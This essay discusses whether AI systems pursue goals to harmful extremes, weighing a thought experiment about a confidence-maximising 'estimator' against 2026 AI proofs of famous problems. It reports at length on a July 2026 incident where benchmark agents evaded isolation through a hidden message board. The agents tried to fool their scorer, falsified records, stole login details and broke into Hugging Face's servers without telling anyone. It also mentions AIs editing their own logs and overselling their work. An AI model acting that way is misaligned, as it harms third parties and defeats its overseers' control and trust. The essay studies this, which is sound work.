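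The dispute hasn't been resolved. A year after the post, Barnett wrote that he had expressed himself carelessly. He restated his main point, which was that around 2015 many people thinking about AI safety expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. Seth Herd, reviewing the post, called it extremely important but badly executed, and thought the discussion had made essentially no progress. Another reviewer thought the whole field had changed its mind. According to this reviewer, people in 2007 thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill them before they could use the result, but by 2023 a language model had extracted approximate values without killing anyone.

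Doing what users intend is also harder than understanding it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger, harder tasks. An AI like this might run only half the checks on an estimate and still report 99% confidence. That failure would be much milder than the estimator's, but it wouldn't come from misreading the request. Some AI agents have judged an action unethical and taken part anyway.

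### Two ways to get an estimator

Someone could create an estimator by writing its goal badly. A programmer might build an agent that uses a language model to generate plans and carries out whichever is expected to give the most confidence in the answer. The model might be able to identify a plan as monstrous, but the program would choose by confidence alone. This case is closest to Piper's story, and language models have made it easier to avoid, because the programmer can also use the model to check whether people would object. Omitting that check would be careless, but programmers often leave safeguards out of software.

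Training could also produce an estimator without anyone writing such a goal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing AI systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers shape the training but don't program every behaviour directly. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of estimation tasks and rewards it for being right and well calibrated. The model might come to care about helping the people who ask, about pleasing whoever grades it, or about well-founded confidence for its own sake. If it cared only about well-founded confidence, it would be an estimator.

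The objection that an AI would understand what people wanted is much weaker against an estimator of this kind. It wouldn't have misread its instructions, and it could know exactly what its makers had hoped for while having a different goal. A participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky pointed out that this problem doesn't depend on human values being especially complicated. If training picked goals at random, even a goal specified by only 50 yes-or-no choices would come up about once in 10^15 attempts. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so the important question is how much control developers have over the result.

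However, a trained estimator is less likely to be single-minded, because a model that learns from human writing and ratings may well end up caring about several things, including people's lives. In the earlier example, killing everyone became a bad plan once the estimator valued each life at a little over a trillionth as much as complete certainty. For a trained estimator to choose that plan, training would have to leave it with almost no concern for people, or produce a system that ignores that concern when it acts.

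The problem would also be harder to spot. People can read a program to see which score it maximises, but they have to infer a trained goal largely from behaviour. CSIS warns that such flexible systems are hard to test exhaustively, and that a model may behave differently when it has tools or memory, or has reason to think it is being tested.

### What Piper has written since

Piper has kept writing about AI, including on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future and alignment that Piper and Ajeya Cotra started. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a 2025 review for The Argument, Piper agrees with about half of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

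Piper accepts that people couldn't contain a superintelligent AI with long-term goals of its own, and compares the attempt to five-year-olds trying to outwit a parent. Piper also finds it convincing that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, without hating anyone, which was the main idea of the 2018 story.

Piper is less sure that people can't shape what an AI wants. Developers have failed to control some behaviour, as when Microsoft's chatbot threatened and tried to seduce a New York Times reporter. But AIs answer 4 every time someone asks for 2 + 2, so training can make some behaviour reliable. Piper was unsure whether training could give an AI wants that are safe for people, and reading the book didn't change that.

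According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares also assume, with hardly any argument, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with them is about this assumption. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT, which would answer questions honestly and want nothing else. Such a system could estimate a number without considering a takeover. But Piper notes that companies are already building agents that act independently, and argues that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence.

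In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (September 2026), Piper was more concerned about human oversight. She writes that AIs sometimes steal credentials or edit their own logs without being asked. Even so, the leading companies plan to hand most of the work of developing new AI to AI, until people do little more than read the results and reports. Fewer people would then be in a position to notice if training produced a goal that nobody wanted.

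## Have real AI systems behaved like this?

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which was something like a test of Minsky's remark about a machine that takes over the planet to settle the hypothesis. Nobody has reported that the system behind the proof took over anything. But four months before the proof, about 700 AI agents that already knew how to produce the answers to a test attacked another company's computers, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

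### Three attempts on famous problems

A failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is in some ways closest to Minsky's story. In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and checked one another's work. In all, it wrote 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce one at a time.

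Claude made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which govern the distribution of the primes, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

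A machine whose only goal was the proof would presumably have sought more computers after 650 failures, but Claude seems to have needed persuading to go on. Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, staff set agents based on an unreleased model to work on several famous problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group, while OpenAI monitored them and kept them isolated. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity,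 in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. It had written about 130 billion tokens, about 4,200 times as many as Claude had in the summer. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

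OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. If OpenAI paid as much for hardware as Anthropic does under its lease, at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, $6.5 million would rent about 13,000 of them for 88 hours. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. This estimate is crude because the cost of running the unreleased model isn't public, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the work would have taken less than a tenth of OpenAI's hardware for under four days.

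Much less is known about the resources behind the Riemann proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November after "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). By his own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques and found the right setting for them, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November.

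The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computing as the blog's author had used on a smaller problem with two ordinary subscriptions. Alpöge didn't disclose the amount, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever ran short of hardware or, if it did, how it responded.

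### What the proofs are evidence of

The Navier–Stokes result shows that an AI can settle a question this hard with a small part of one company's machines. The Riemann proof probably shows the same, although Anthropic's share of the hardware is unknown. Both are evidence against the idea that a machine would need the whole planet to solve such problems.

However, a machine deciding whether to seize more hardware would have to rely on what it expected beforehand, and hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting a proof in about 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When someone asked Claude itself how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

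Suppose a machine wanted only the proof, believed that figure and thought all the world's hardware would raise its chance to 10%. If a failed takeover would leave it with no chance, then by the earlier formula it should attempt one whenever the chance of success is above 0.0005/0.1, or 0.5%. Nobody has reported any takeover attempt in these runs. The models may have thought a takeover was hopeless, but the simpler explanation is that they didn't want only the proof, since a machine that did wouldn't have needed Sumner's encouragement.

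We can learn less from the proofs about Piper's version, because a computer-checked proof leaves almost no doubt. Once several programs had confirmed the 17 million lines, more hardware could have added very little confidence. The estimator might never become that certain of its number.

People also gave these systems hardware before the systems had any reason to take it. When OpenAI's agents made progress, the staff assigned more agents to the problem and replaced the model with a better-trained version. The estimator would have to compare seizing computers with the easier plan of letting people provide them, which worked within days in September. Companies may be less willing to provide hardware for calculating a number more precisely than anyone needs.

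Yudkowsky found the Riemann proof alarming for a different reason. He called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test of success, including making better AI. Williams thinks he may be right, but also that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same systems could struggle to plan a wedding. Their disagreement is about what such systems will be able to do. The July 2026 incident is more relevant to whether they would take hardware that nobody gave them.

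### The agents that wanted to be sure of passing

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw isn't serious enough to give access to the flag. They hadn't intended this, and the agents' instructions didn't mention it.

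Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes for the others in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

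Within an hour, one agent suggested that there was a general way to calculate the flags. Cotra explains in Dwarkesh's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that another agent had solved its own task properly, so within four hours it could confirm that the calculated flag matched the real one. After that, any agent that had read the board could produce the answer to its task.

The agents didn't think that would be enough, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

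Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make the scorer accept them. Some tried to learn how it worked, and others tried to falsify the records they thought it would read. Others wrote easier versions of the programs they had to attack and tried to get the system to use those instead. An estimator would be doing much the same thing if it took control of the thermostat to make the temperature easier to forecast.

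The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for the site. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

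Like the estimator, the agents had an answer and took what belonged to others to be surer that it would count. The argument from remaining doubt predicts this kind of behaviour, but it is about the tiny doubt left when a machine is almost certain. These agents had a large doubt, which was reasonable given what they had read but turned out to be wrong.

### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the sender of each. They found a definite or likely sender for 99.

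Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had been involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

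About 7% of the transcripts also contain entries that agents falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, and subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out. They couldn't run the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions are important for comparing these agents with the estimator.

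### Why the agents joined

The investigators had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
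| To explore in case something turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The AI labeled learning about the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely, and note that the two main reasons were often hard to tell apart.

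Most of these are instrumental goals, and none is a wish to harm Hugging Face. The third row comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because two-thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or login details for general use. One of the attack's coordinators hoped that private records might contain something new and help the "broader ecosystem", even if they didn't help with its own task.

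This is good evidence that current AI systems can seek resources as a means to an end without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents with very different final goals. The agents had different programs to attack, but they all had the same kind of test to pass, and about 95% were copies of one research model. The evidence would be stronger if a thousand agents with unrelated goals, such as writing a novel or planning a railway, had gone after the same login details.

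The agents also had a different goal from the estimator's. To get information and access, they used computers that nobody had given them, including one set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal, through which they reached the internet. None of the main projects that the investigators describe was an attempt to gather hardware for more calculation. More calculation wouldn't have revealed how the scorer worked, because the agents lacked data, like the estimator that needs a telescope to track an asteroid.

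### Weighing the risks

Some agents weighed risks against benefits, much as in the earlier formula. One of them, 49903, had proposed an experiment that agents could run as they submitted their answers. The experiment would send information about the scorer back to the board, but it could also ruin the submission. When 49903's own turn came to try an ambitious version, it estimated that success would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk to its task might be more than 20%. It cancelled the experiment because it had a good chance of passing and so had too much to lose.

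Other agents thought they had nothing to lose. Many had already seen the calculated flag for their task and called themselves "poisoned", because they believed the scorer would fail them for it even if they later found the flag honestly. One such agent had a large budget left when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the formula's terms, its c0 was close to zero, so it could accept almost any risk.

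But an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to volunteer for an experiment that could only benefit others, so the formula doesn't explain why this one did. Agents also shared discoveries freely, and several seem to have crashed their own runs in experiments. This behavior doesn't fit a simple prediction that AI agents will try to keep running, but it does fit Bostrom's exception for software that can copy itself.

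Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity by working together assumed that they would cooperate. These agents did so within hours, even though they had different tasks and OpenAI had tried to isolate them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others invented rules for vetoing risky plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, a system of signatures. They quarrelled and got in one another's way, but together they did things that the investigators doubt any one of them could have done alone.

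The agents could easily cooperate because one could pass its test without making another fail. But two AIs estimating different numbers would compete for the same chips.

### Training and impossible tasks

According to Cotra, the incident began because many agents had impossible tasks and OpenAI had trained them "to be very persistent" even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI itself called the main research model the "highly-persistent internal model".

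Training might explain other behaviour as well as the persistence. According to an OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another. If training had rewarded this kind of behaviour, an agent might look for login details or join a team out of habit, without working out that it would help. Wijk and colleagues found some signs of this. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would serve their purpose, and many joined a team without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

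Agent 49903's calculation is harder to explain as habit. Habit and reasoning from a goal could both be part of the explanation, since training may have taught the models a general habit of looking for useful means. The difference matters for predicting what such agents will do next, because habits should appear mainly in situations like those in training, while an agent that reasons from its goal could find a use for resources its trainers never thought of.

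The impossible tasks are less of a rival explanation, because they help explain when agents look for other means. An agent that can't succeed honestly has little to lose by breaking the rules, like the estimator whose makers are about to replace it. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents on the board had impossible tasks. Some with possible tasks took part too, though Cotra wasn't sure of the numbers. The investigation didn't test the same model on possible tasks alone, which would have shown how much the impossible ones mattered.

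Without such a comparison, the figures can't show how often AI agents in general would do this. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of those that OpenAI launched. But the others may never have found the board, so nobody knows how many would have joined. The more than 90% that took part in the attack were mostly copies of one model, reading the same messages and watching one another join, so their choices can't be counted as hundreds of independent decisions.

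### What they knew about other people's wishes

The agents understood their instructions, which told them to use only the intended flaw. In the transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task, and none concluded that the attack was part of it. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such knowledge rarely stopped these agents, although critics of Piper's story expect it to restrain a capable AI.

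The agents sometimes held back from causing harm. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. So at least some of the agents gave other people's interests a little weight, though usually not enough to outweigh passing the test, whereas the estimator in the thought experiment gives them none.

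The agents tried hard to fool an automated scorer and get past security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. None of the agents told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. According to the AI that analysed these cases, they decided it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it.

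### What stopped them

The table compares these cases with the estimator.

| Case | Goal | What it took | Regard for people | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator | To be surer of a number | All the world's computers | None | Nothing |
| Claude, summer 2026 | To prove the Riemann hypothesis | Nothing, as far as Anthropic reports | Asked for a human expert to check its work | It wrote up a partial result |
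| OpenAI's agents, September 2026 | To solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Extra agents that staff assigned to it | No conflict reported | A proof that a computer could check |
| Claude and Alpöge, November 2026 | To prove the Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | Worked with a mathematician | A proof that a computer could check |
| The ExploitGym agents, July 2026 | To pass a test | Access to other companies' machines and data | Some, but it rarely changed what they did | Most runs stopped suddenly, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |

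The mathematical work ended when there was a result to hand over, but in July most of the agents kept working after they had their answers, until something outside their control stopped them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them noticed that its login had stopped working and posted a note to tell the others.

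OpenAI had already tried once to stop this kind of communication. In June, agents had been leaving one another messages in the same software store, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a clean copy and erased the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day the new agents had found their own way to communicate.

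The messages from July remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. According to Cotra, who was relying on OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model came across the old board on 19 July. They continued the earlier agents' attempt to swap the impossible programs for easier ones, and eventually found a way.
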